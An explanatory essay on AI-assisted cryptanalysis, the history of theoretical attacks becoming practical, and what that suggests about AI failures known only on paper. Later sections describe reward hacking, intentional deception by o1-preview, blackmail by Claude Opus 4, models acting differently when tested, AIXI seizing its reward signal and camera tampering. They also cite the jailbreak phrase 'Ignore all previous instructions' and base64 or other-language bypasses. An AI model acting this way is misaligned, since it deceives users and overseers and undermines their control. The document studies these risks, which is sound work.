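AI also helped refute an attack. In June 2026 four cryptographers proposed a way to recover HAWK keys in polynomial time, which would have been far worse for HAWK than the attack Anthropic published. Their argument relied on four unproved assumptions. Saarinen spent two days implementing the method with AI models, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. When he doubled the problem size from 8 to 16, his estimate of the tries needed rose from hundreds to tens of thousands, much too fast for a polynomial-time attack. He traced the error to one of the assumptions. His test came ten days after the paper, whereas Schneier had feared in 2002 that such tests would come too late.

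### Turning a known flaw into a program

HAWK is only one scheme, but *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on 191 tasks, most of them based on schemes from NIST's contests. To pass, a model had to write a program that broke the scheme again with fresh keys, so nobody had to judge whether its argument was sound. The team included Anthropic researchers.

Researchers already knew of practical attacks on 49 of the schemes, and each model broke between 65 and 86 percent of these. Claude Mythos 5 broke the most, with 42. Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had broken nine. When the models failed, they had usually found the right weakness but run out of time to write or run the attack. With sixteen hours instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49.

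All but four of the other 142 schemes had no known practical attack. The models broke 14 of them at full strength, but ten of these attacks exploited bugs in the sample code and two exploited gaps in the specification. Only the attacks on SpoC and KINDI exploited flaws in the design itself.

SpoC encrypts and authenticates messages on small devices. One version skips an initial scrambling step if there is nothing to encrypt or authenticate. An attacker who asks for the encryption of one empty message and one short message can work out the cipher's internal state after a single scrambling step, then run that step backwards to get the key. Two models found this attack independently. KINDI's designers left out a standard decryption check because of a faulty proof that the scheme didn't need it. Mythos 5 used the error to recover the key.

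In November 2026 MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, described further results in *Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model*. Its model took 0.045 seconds to find collisions in Waterfall-256, a hash function on which earlier attacks were only theoretical. It also broke the designs of Blender-256 and LOCKER, two of the schemes that had been broken only through bugs in CryptanalysisBench. For LOCKER, it shrank the table of equations an attacker has to solve from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes.

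The models in CryptanalysisBench were worse at inventing new methods. In May 2026, after the models' training data ended, cryptographers published an attack on a component of AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. It recovers a secret that someone has reused with at least 11 different public values. Two models found a simpler attack that worked with 25 values, but no model succeeded with 15 or 11, and none reproduced the published method.

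The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a block cipher for small devices, needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 operations, so nobody could run it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview developed a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs on a desktop computer. Anthropic gives its running time as under an hour in one place and a few hours in another. The attack does not break the full cipher.

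The model improved attacks on SHA-1, which people had studied for much longer, by less than a factor of ten. AI may therefore find the most in schemes that few experts have examined closely.

### Checking the results

Anyone can check the HAWK-256 attack by running it, but most theoretical attacks can't be run. One example is Mythos Preview's attack on 7-round AES. The model developed it in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks checking is the new bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones.

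Computer-checked proofs can remove part of this burden. In November 2026, Anthropic published such proofs with a quantum attack on lattice-based standards, though the attack is far from practical (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). People still have to check that the proven statement is the one they care about.

In *AI grinding*, Olejnik, a computer scientist with no doctorate in cryptography, writes that AI makes it easy to get ideas, but that getting rid of the bad ones is hard. He found a fatal flaw in a newly published encryption scheme on the day he started examining it. He and the mathematician Bartosz Naskrecki developed a workflow in which AI agents propose many attacks and test them before a person looks at the survivors. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reports that eight published constructions failed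 at their stated parameters or did not meet their claims. One was a commitment scheme, which is supposed to lock a message in so that its sender can't change it later. The rule for checking a message allowed the sender to multiply both sides of an equation by zero, which reduced it to 0 = 0 and let the sender claim to have committed to any message.

AI also makes it easier to test an attack on a weakened cipher. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) reports that writing the programs for such a test once took weeks and now takes AI agents hours. It also warns that models give up too early when earlier papers describe an approach as blocked. Anthropic had the same problem with AES. In its first runs, Mythos Preview insisted there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher. It found the new attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking.

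## Attacks that have stayed theoretical, and how often schemes fall

AES has been broken in the strict sense more than once, and none of the breaks has helped anyone read an encrypted message.

### AES and its security margin

In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich published an attack on all 14 rounds of AES-256, the version with a 256-bit key. It needs about 2^99.5 operations instead of 2^256, a far larger reduction than anyone has achieved against MD5 or SHA-1. But it is a related-key attack, which means the attacker needs text encrypted under several keys that differ in ways the attacker chose. Software that picks its keys at random never uses keys related in this way. WEP's packet keys came closer, because they all ended in the same secret bytes.

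The attack exploits the way AES-256 expands its key into a separate key for each round, and it doesn't work on AES-128. Schneier therefore advised new applications to use AES-128, though he saw no reason for anyone already using AES-256 to switch.

The biclique attack, which Andrey Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published in 2011, needs no related keys and works on every version of AES. Against AES-128 it takes about 2^126 operations. The attacker still tries every key, but sorts the keys into 2^112 groups of 2^16 whose encryptions share many steps, and does the shared steps only once. Each group takes about as much work as 2^14 full encryptions, so the attack is roughly four times as fast as brute force. A billion machines doing ten billion encryptions a second each would still need about 270 billion years. Later refinements have only roughly halved the work.

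Mythos Preview's 2026 attack on 7-round AES builds on earlier attacks that store a huge table of intermediate results and search it for matches. At one stage, those attacks had to try 256 values and look up each one. Anthropic reports that the model found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some other improvements the attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as before. At ten billion blocks a second, a computer would still take about 130 trillion years just to encrypt the 2^105 chosen plaintexts the attack needs.

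In 2000 a team that included Ferguson and Schneier attacked 7 of AES-128's 10 rounds, using about 2^120 operations and nearly every possible plaintext block. Others have since cut the work to 2^89 operations, but apart from sped-up key searches like the biclique attack, no attack has reached an eighth round. Cryptographers call the remaining three rounds the security margin.

A margin can also disappear quickly. At the start of 2005, researchers had published an attack on 53 of SHA-1's 80 steps, about the same share as 7 rounds out of 10. Within weeks, Wang's team had an attack on all 80 steps.

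Extra rounds give a cipher a larger security margin but make it slower. The designers of Serpent, another finalist in the AES contest, thought 16 rounds would be enough and specified 32. NIST rated Serpent's margin as high and Rijndael's as adequate, and it chose Rijndael, which was much faster in software, as AES. The best published attacks on Serpent reach 12 of its 32 rounds and are far from practical. Mythos Preview has found a practical attack on 6 rounds, where earlier attacks needed more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts.

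### DES and the shortcut nobody needed

The attack that takes 17 bits off the DES key is linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. He found equations that XOR certain bits of the plaintext, the ciphertext and the key, and that hold slightly more or less than half the time, with a difference from one half of about 2^-21. As with the biases in RC4, the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of this difference, so the attack needs about 2^42 blocks of known plaintext.

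In 1994 Matsui used linear cryptanalysis to recover a DES key from 2^43 blocks of known plaintext and their ciphertext. This took twelve workstations 50 days, 40 of which were spent generating the text. The attack was thus demonstrated three years before anyone publicly found a DES key by brute force. But a real eavesdropper would have had to collect all that text, while brute force needs only a block or two. Once the $250,000 machine of 1998 could search all the keys in a few days, attackers had no reason to use linear cryptanalysis. It mattered more to designers, who built AES to resist it.

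DES did become unsafe, then, but because its key was too short, which critics had said since the 1970s.

### Why HMAC-MD5 survived

HMAC is a way of turning a hash function H into a message authentication code. It makes two keys, K1 and K2, from one secret and hashes twice:

tag = H(K2 | H(K1 | message))

MD5 collisions now take very little computation to find, but HMAC with MD5 still has no practical attack. Someone computing an ordinary MD5 collision knows the function's state at every step and uses it to pick message words that satisfy the early conditions of the differential path. In HMAC the first block is secret, so the attacker doesn't know the state in which the message begins and can't test candidates offline. The attacker has to request tags from the key holder until two match, which takes about 2^64 requests, or more than half a million years at a million requests a second.

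In 2006 Mihir Bellare proved that HMAC can be secure even if attackers can find collisions in its hash function, as long as the hash function's compression function behaves unpredictably to an attacker who doesn't know the key. MD5's compression function appears to meet this condition. In 2009 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues described an attack that would need 2^97 requests just to tell whether an HMAC used MD5 or an ideal hash function.

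The Internet Engineering Task Force concluded in 2011 that removing HMAC-MD5 from existing protocols might not be urgent, but that new ones should not include it. That advice has held up. RADIUS also combined MD5 with a secret, but put the secret last, and its defenders wrongly thought this was good enough. Whether a flaw in a component matters can depend on a detail as small as where the secret goes.

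### Announced attacks that were wrong

XSL was the attack on AES that worried Schneier in 2002 because nobody could run it. Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk wrote AES-128 as about 8,000 quadratic equations in 1,600 unknowns and proposed a method for solving them. In 2005 Carlos Cid and Gaëtan Leurent showed that the method doesn't work as proposed.

A more alarming claim lasted eight days. On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a 63-page paper with a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. The algorithm would have broken most lattice-based schemes for computing on encrypted data and come much closer to breaking the encryption and signature schemes that NIST was about to standardize. Schneier's essay *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* explains that the first eight of the algorithm's nine steps prepare a quantum state, and the ninth fails because it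 relies on that state repeating at regular intervals, which it doesn't. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found the mistake.

No existing quantum computer could have run the algorithm, so the experts had to find the error by reading. Craig Gentry, who invented the first scheme for arbitrary computation on encrypted data, said in effect that an attack that doesn't work changes nothing. Adi Shamir thought the failed attack was psychologically significant because it showed how much about quantum attacks on lattices was still undiscovered. Schneier agreed with Shamir and expected more results, and one arrived two and a half years later.

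### The lattice algorithm of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, for the kind of lattice problem that underlies two new NIST standards, ML-KEM for key agreement and ML-DSA for signatures. The algorithm came with computer-checked proofs, which guard against a faulty step like Chen's. But Martin reports that only AI models have checked whether the formal statements behind those proofs match the papers, so an error is still possible. He also reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, usually together with an older algorithm.

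Both standards rely on a problem called learning with errors (LWE). The public key amounts to a list of linear equations whose unknowns are secret, with a small random error added to each. Anyone could solve the equations with school algebra if they were exact, but because of the errors, the best known attacks involve searching for short vectors in a lattice with hundreds of dimensions.

In an unstructured scheme, all the coefficients in the equations are random, which makes the key large. The standards use structured lattices instead. One polynomial with n coefficients determines an n-by-n block of the equations, so the key is much smaller. The number n is called the degree, and the rank, k, is the number of blocks along one side. ML-KEM always uses n = 256, with k = 2, 3 or 4.

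The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, saw the results two weeks before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this is n^(C · log n) for some constant C, or 2^(C · (log n)²) with logarithms to base 2. When n doubles from 256 to 512, (log n)² rises only from 64 to 81. The exponent of the older attacks roughly doubles.

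But C can be very large. For example, with invented constants, an older attack at rank 2 might take 2^(0.56n) operations and the new one 2^(16 · (log n)²).

| Degree n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^143 | 2^1024 |
| 1,024 | 2^573 | 2^1600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2294 | 2^2304 |
| 16,384 | 2^9175 | 2^3136 |

The work required by the new attack grows much more slowly, so it eventually becomes the faster of the two, but only at sizes where neither is practical. Computer scientists call such an algorithm "galactic". The real constants are worse for the attacker than the ones used here. CIRG used AI models to optimize the attack, and estimates that it would still need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

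The stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA also don't help the attack, because their designers raised k and left n at 256. Since k is in the exponent too, raising it means the new attack needs more computation and brings it no closer to outperforming the old ones. FN-DSA, a related signature scheme, does raise n for its stronger version, from 512 to 1,024. But Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that all the degrees in use are much too small for the attack to have an advantage.

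This shows that a scaled-up version of the standards would be weaker than people thought, but it isn't yet even a theoretical attack on them at the sizes in use.

The result matters more as part of a series. Bernstein's *Understanding lattice risks*, posted on the cr.yp.to blog in June 2026, reviewed the history. Lattices of rank 1, called ideal lattices, once looked like a solid basis for cryptography. Then researchers found a quantum attack that breaks Gentry's 2009 scheme, in its usual form, in polynomial time. The designers of Kyber, which became ML-KEM, chose a higher rank in 2017 and cited the progress against rank 1. Bernstein asked whether attacks would stay limited to rank 1 or whether this barrier would be broken too, as earlier ones had been. Five months later Anthropic's algorithm worked against higher ranks, though only for very large n and more slowly than the attack on rank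 1.

Ordinary lattice attacks have improved as well. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking a lattice scheme of dimension 256 would take about 2^150 operations. Bernstein says the true figure is now far lower, after a series of papers that each reduced it by a few bits.

CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements to the new attack soon, and says the key question is whether they will reduce the resources needed to break schemes in use. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than this attack needs. It also advises people to use the highest security level practical for them, to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and to build systems in which a broken scheme is easy to replace. It wants NIST to standardize more kinds of public-key scheme, even if they are less efficient.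 NIST has already chosen one backup for ML-KEM, called HQC, which doesn't use lattices.

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried to turn the algorithm into a practical threat and concluded that it couldn't. The company is now somewhat less confident in structured lattices over the long run. Three companion papers strengthened the case for unstructured ones.

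### Classical results and the official response

A footnote in CIRG's statement mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. They build on an OpenAI model's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis was, roughly, that solving a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables takes a number of steps exponential in n. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive one such attack. The attack rewrites certain LWE problems as networks of yes-or-no constraints and applies OpenAI's method.

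These attacks are even further from practical use than Anthropic's. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm only does exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer.

Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, presents a classical algorithm for unstructured lattices that lowers the exponent in the running time for some versions of LWE to the order of n / ln ln n. The divisor is about 1.9 when n is a thousand and 2.6 when n is a million, so the gain is negligible at any realistic size. Hu notes that the analysis doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM.

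On 2 December three US agencies, including the NSA, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's paper. The NSA's guidance from the same day left the lattice standards unchanged. A day later NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organizations to move to them faster.

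### How often do schemes fall?

The best-known count of broken schemes comes from Bernstein's 2023 paper *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*. He looked at the 69 submissions in the first round of NIST's post-quantum contest, which began in 2017, and counted a submission as broken if its smallest proposed version turned out to be easier to break than AES-128.

| Group | Submissions | Broken by 2023 |
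|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 48 percent |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 25 percent |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 36 percent |

The schemes that NIST's experts picked did worse than those that had only survived the first round. Part of the reason may be that cryptanalysts concentrate on the schemes still under consideration.

SIKE got further than most, advancing to NIST's fourth round on 5 July 2022. Its keys were very small, and the best known attack on it had barely improved in a decade. At the end of July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core.

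A SIKE secret key is a path between two elliptic curves. Finding a path between two curves is still hard in general. But to arrive at the same shared key, each side also had to publish where its secret path sends certain points. Castryck and Decru used those points and a theorem Ernst Kani proved in 1997 to check guesses at the path one step at a time. Christophe Petit had warned in 2017 that the extra points could be dangerous, but his attacks worked only on unusual variants of the scheme.

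SHA-1's users had twelve years between the first theoretical attack and the first collision, while SIKE's users had no such gap. Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections in 2019, but they combined it with an established elliptic-curve method, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed the traffic.

Bernstein's percentages show that new public-key schemes fail often, even after years of expert review. HAWK, withdrawn in 2026, is an example. The percentages are minimums, as he points out, because they include only published failures. They are much weaker evidence about mature ciphers. The AES contest and NIST's later hash function contest had five finalists each, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full version of any of the ten. A public-key scheme needs neat mathematical structure that may also help an attacker, whereas the designer of a cipher or hash function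 can add rounds of deliberately messy scrambling. MD5, SHA-1 and RC4 had no such structure and were still broken, but none of them had been through an open contest.

A count of broken schemes also can't show how often a theoretical attack becomes practical. To measure that, someone would have to list theoretical attacks as they were published and follow each one, including the hundreds of forgotten reduced-round attacks. Bernstein's definition of "broken" doesn't separate practical breaks from theoretical ones. It covers SIKE, which was broken in an hour of computing, and also schemes that fall a few bits short of their security target but that nobody can attack in practice. A practical attack may still go unused, as Spectre apparently has.

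Results from AI models have a similar gap. Naskrecki reports that eight published constructions failed and three other targets yielded no attack, but eight out of eleven is not a failure rate, because the researchers chose the targets. CryptanalysisBench comes closer to measuring a failure rate because it fixed its list of schemes in advance. Leaving aside the 49 schemes with known attacks, the models, working within limits on time and money, found design flaws in only two of 142. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each.

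## The argument from these precedents to AI failures known only on paper

Some AI researchers think that people who dismiss paper-only AI failures are repeating an old mistake from computer security. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. Experts have often discounted weaknesses that existed only on paper.
2. Many of those weaknesses became working attacks as attackers' resources and methods improved.
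3. People now discount paper-only AI failures on the same ground, that nobody has observed them.
4. So the absence of a demonstration is weak evidence of safety, above all while AI is becoming more capable.

The first two premises rest on cases like SHA-1, which companies kept using because a collision seemed impractical. Dan Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University, gave a commercial reason for this kind of delay in *A Disaster Foretold*, a newspaper feature about the L0pht. He said people spend money only on "real problems, as opposed to hypothetical ones".

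The third premise is harder to document. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated it in two fictional dialogues. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a start-up is building drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. It plans to think about security only once it has a prototype, because it considers anything earlier "pure speculation". The story illustrates the attitude but isn't evidence of how many AI developers share it.

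### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The argument has a weak conclusion, that people shouldn't dismiss an AI failure merely because nobody has observed it, and a strong one, that they should expect the failure to happen.

The weak conclusion requires only that "nobody has done it" has been an unreliable reason to dismiss an attack in the past. There may still be other reasons to dismiss an AI failure. The argument for it may contain a mistake, as the argument for the XSL attack on AES did, or the failure may need conditions that never arise, like the related keys in the 2009 attack on AES-256.

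The strong conclusion depends on what share of theoretical weaknesses become practical, which nobody has measured. "Many" in the second premise could still be a small fraction. Schneier has for years quoted the maxim that attacks only get better, but he doesn't draw the strong conclusion about machine learning. He wrote in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2023; first published in 2020) that even "broken" ciphers are usable in practice because breaking into the computer is easier than breaking the cipher. He expected most attacks on machine-learning systems to go through ordinary software too.

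Some AI failures that were first predicted in theory have since been observed. Theorists had warned that an AI might collect its reward without doing what its designers wanted, and *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) cites a documented case in an OpenAI model. It also reports intentional deception by OpenAI's o1-preview, a kind of behavior that alignment researchers had already been trying to rule out in theoretical work. These two cases support the conclusion that some predicted failures occur, but because they were picked in hindsight, they don't show how often.

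### How much a clean record is worth

The value of a clean record depends on how likely the tests were to expose a real failure. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a failure is real, and the tests would expose a real one with probability t. If the tests find nothing, the probability that the failure is real falls to

(1 − t) / (2 − t).

That probability is about 9 percent if t is 90 percent, but 47 percent if t is 10 percent, so in the second case the tests have hardly changed it.

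Nobody published a SHA-1 collision between 2005 and 2017, but nobody had done the roughly 2^63 computations needed to find one. The lack of a collision in those twelve years was therefore almost no evidence that Wang's attack was wrong. Similarly, testing current models can't expose an AI failure that requires an ability they lack, which is why the fourth premise includes rising capability.

Ordinary testing can also miss failures that are possible today. In MIRI's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 different inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. A tester who tried a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but someone who understood the program might construct one. Yudkowsky adds that even without an enemy, something that selects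 strongly for unusual outcomes could find such an input, and he thinks a powerful AI's own search for ways to reach a goal could do that.

The best evidence that a system can be weak even when no known attack has succeeded comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) describes how he and three colleagues broke all thirteen published defenses they tested. The inventors of ten had tried to break their own defense with an attack designed for it, but those attacks were too weak to succeed. Many of the defenses just obstructed gradient descent, the step-by-step search that most attacks use. This was a known problem, and the inventors had argued at length, wrongly in every case, that it didn't explain their results.

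Nicholas Carlini later told alignment researchers about an even simpler case in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The inventors of a defense published at a leading security conference had attacked their own model, and the attack made it *more* accurate. Carlini changed one character of the code so that the search ran in the opposite direction, and accuracy under attack fell to 5 percent. He expected language models to be harder to test, because an image classifier's answer is either right or wrong, while nobody can write down a formula for "never explains how to build a bomb".

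A model might also behave differently when someone is testing it. Williams-King and his colleagues compare this to malware, which analysts run inside a simulated computer to see what it does. Some malware looks for signs of the simulation, such as an unusually small hard drive, and stays harmless if it finds them. If an AI did the same, t would be very small for the failures that matter most.

### A flaw as evidence of a false belief

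Yudkowsky's own argument depends much less on how often theoretical attacks become practical. He contrasts two reactions to an input that crashes a computer. People with what he calls ordinary paranoia think a crash is less serious than stolen data and want proof that an attacker can use the bug before they treat it as critical. Someone with the security mindset, a term he takes from Schneier, reasons that the system was not supposed to crash, so "my beliefs about how this system works are false", and nobody knows how else they are wrong. OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, takes this approach and treats every bug that might crash it as a critical security hole.

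The same dialogue quotes a real example from a security blog. Companies used to send automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, and assumed that replies went nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by thinking hard about what the replies might contain, but it could also have used an address it controlled, which required no such insight.

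Yudkowsky has also used one of the historical attacks directly. He imagines a machine that compares a typed password with the stored one and answers only "Yep" or "Nope". Its builder has proved mathematically that it never gives any other answer, and keeps it in a fortress. But the program compares the passwords one character at a time and stops at the first difference, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. The proof doesn't cover how long the answers take, and an attacker can use the differences in timing to find the password character by character. The builder can't believe this would work over the Internet, and a cryptographer cites the 2003 timing attack on web servers.

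Cryptographers defend their strict definition of a break with a similar argument. The argument holds even if nobody ever exploits the particular flaw, but it gives a developer with limited time no way to choose among flaws. Yudkowsky's answer is to look at the stakes. In his second dialogue, he accepts that fixing bugs as they appear is often sensible for software that can't destroy anything important. He thinks an AI that may become smarter than its builders belongs at the other extreme, with space probes and nuclear reactors.

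### Rejecting a method because of a story

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a research method based on the weak conclusion. He alternates between proposing a way to train an AI and looking for a plausible story in which that training produces an AI that deliberately deceives people and resists correction. He rejects the proposal if he finds even one such story.

In one proposal, the AI predicts what a set of cameras would show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. In Christiano's failure story, the AI finds a plan to tamper with the cameras so that they show something better than any real outcome. He thought this was likely to happen eventually but far from certain. The story was consistent with everything he knew about the world, and that was enough for him to look for another method.

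A story about how an AI could fail can itself be wrong. One of Christiano's required an AI to simulate, in atomic detail, a part of the world that included the computer running the simulation, which is impossible. He dropped that version, though a less extreme one held up. Cryptographers treat theoretical attacks in roughly the same way, taking them seriously until someone finds the error. Christiano put his chance of finding a method that withstands all such failure stories at 25 to 50 percent.

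Williams-King and his colleagues reach a similar view from attacks that people have already carried out. Developers typically give a language model its instructions and the user's text as one continuous string, with no strict boundary between them. For 22 months, until July 2024, users could override the developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions". Williams-King and his colleagues compare this with bugs that let attackers pass off data as program code, which decades of patches have failed to eliminate. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers find defenses based on sounder principles. This is a strong prediction, but it concerns a kind of attack that already works, so it depends much less on the precedents than a prediction about a failure known only on paper would.

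### Standards of evidence

In *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018), David Evans compared security fields by how often an attack succeeds against the best available systems. Carlini credited Evans for the idea in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019) and added the point at which researchers in each field consider a system broken.

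| Field | Attack's chance of success | Broken if the chance is |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| System security | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 | 2^0 |

By Carlini's half-joking standard, a machine-learning defense is good if it stops half of all attacks and broken only if it stops none.

A cipher can lose several bits of security and still protect everyone who uses it, as AES has. Machine-learning defenses have no comparable safety margin, so a newly discovered flaw could cause real failures much sooner. But cryptographers also state their claims precisely enough for a flaw on paper to refute them. Schneier compared machine-learning security to the cryptanalysis of the 1990s. Carlini thought it was more like "crypto pre-Shannon", before Claude Shannon gave the subject a mathematical theory in the 1940s.

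AI theory has at least one failure that anyone can check on paper. AIXI, a design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a complete mathematical description of a general AI, although no computer could run it. It chooses whatever actions bring it the most reward, and Hutter imagined that its programmers would control the reward signal. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the signal. Since the design was fully specified, nobody could reply that Hay had misread it. People who predict failures in trained models rarely have such a specification to point to.

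### What cryptographers do with a theoretical attack

In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would break RSA on a large quantum computer. No such computer existed, but research on replacements began almost immediately, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once such a computer exists, so replacing RSA only after a demonstration would be too late for any recorded message that must still be secret then.

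For an AI developer, the same response would mean starting work on an alternative when someone gives a credible argument that the current training method will fail, though not necessarily abandoning that method at once. Decisions that can't be reversed would need more caution. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one it has published for anyone to download.

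Starting early matters because security is hard to add afterwards. *Security Mindset*, a list of lessons for AI alignment by someone who has worked in computer security since 2000, says that a system designed without a security feature won't acquire it by accident. Developers mostly add safety training after a model has learned nearly everything else. Williams-King and his colleagues think this explains why a model may refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language or in base64, a standard way of encoding data as text.

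Cryptographers also widen their security margins so that they don't have to predict how far an attack will improve. Yudkowsky proposed something similar for an AI that improves itself. When told that such a system was unlikely to gain power very quickly, he replied that its safety shouldn't depend on that guess. The developers could measure how much the system improves and have it stop at a fixed limit until a person approves the change. If this works as intended, it protects them however fast the system improves.

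The last part of the response is to keep systems easy to replace, unlike SHA-1 in Git. An AI developer could keep an older model ready to take over and avoid building products that work with only one model or oversight method.

All this takes time and money. Yudkowsky's fictional security expert estimates that making a new kind of system secure adds at least two years or 50 percent to its development time, whichever is less. Williams-King and his colleagues report that NASA spends about $30 million a year on one 400,000-line program, or $75 a line. The program has about 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, compared with 15 to 50 in typical professional software. Even with standards like these, NASA has lost missions worth hundreds of millions of dollars to software faults.

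## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Large-scale precautions need a good reason, and an AI failure known only on paper is usually a weaker reason than a theoretical attack in cryptography. Anyone who doubted Wang's 2005 attack on SHA-1 could work through the method, check the count of 2^69 computations, and try it on a version of SHA-1 with fewer steps. A typical account of AI failure depends on a guess about what goals or habits training will produce, which nobody can yet calculate.

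### A method or a conjecture

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book predicts that AIs trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences alien to ours and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and his colleagues want a theory that also makes predictions about today's weaker systems, so that someone could test it without waiting for a hostile superintelligence. They say the book offers no such theory.

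Yudkowsky and Soares list bad behavior by current models, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts this behavior. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and flattery are rare in these models and thoroughly human, so the list fits a theory of human drives better. If both sides can claim the same evidence, their theories are too vague to be tested by it, whereas anyone can check whether two PDF files share a SHA-1 hash by computing both hashes.

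In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Wei Dai (2025) describes how cryptographers settle disputes over whether a design is secure. As an intern at a large software company, he had to break a random-number generator that a confident colleague had invented for a product. Dai had no experience with this kind of cryptanalysis, but he quickly demonstrated an attack, and the colleague gave up. Dai says such "clean attacks" are rarely possible on the philosophical ideas behind AI alignment. A critic can usually show only that an idea has a strange implication, which a stubborn defender can accept. People who wrongly think their AI design is safe are also hard to refute for this reason, which makes Dai more pessimistic.

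Hackers have a rule for unproven claims, "POC or GTFO", meaning that anyone without a proof of concept should leave. The forum user lc recommended it to alignment researchers in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023). In lc's invented example, a party guest warns a developer that programs written in C can overwrite their own memory. The guest supposes that an attacker would replace the program's code, so the developer makes the code read-only. Years later, an attacker takes over the program in another way.

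In a second version, the developer demands a demonstration. After eight weeks of work, the guest finds that the real attack changes the address a function returns to, so that the program jumps into data the attacker sent. The two can now choose a defense against that, though lc adds that attackers will eventually get around it too. The guest was right about the flaw in both versions, but in the first, the wrong details led to a useless defense.

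The best reply is that some failures may require abilities that current models lack, so waiting for a demonstration could mean waiting for the failure itself. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues made this point, and complained that when researchers produce a predicted behavior in the lab, critics call the setup artificial. A commenter on lc's post proposed a milder rule: show a proof of concept or "admit you're unsure".

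The milder rule fits the record better, since SHA-1's users would have waited until 2017 under lc's. But cryptographers who acted before a demonstration had a method they could check, such as Wang's attack or Shor's quantum algorithm. Most AI failures known only on paper haven't reached the stage that cryptographers would call a theoretical attack, which weakens the comparison more than the other objections do.

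### Whether anyone is attacking

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argued that training an AI to have good values is mostly unlike computer security, because nobody is trying to make it fail. A defense that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, since attackers will switch to the ones that work. A training technique that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time has no such opponent, because gradient descent, the process that adjusts the model, isn't a search for ways around the technique.

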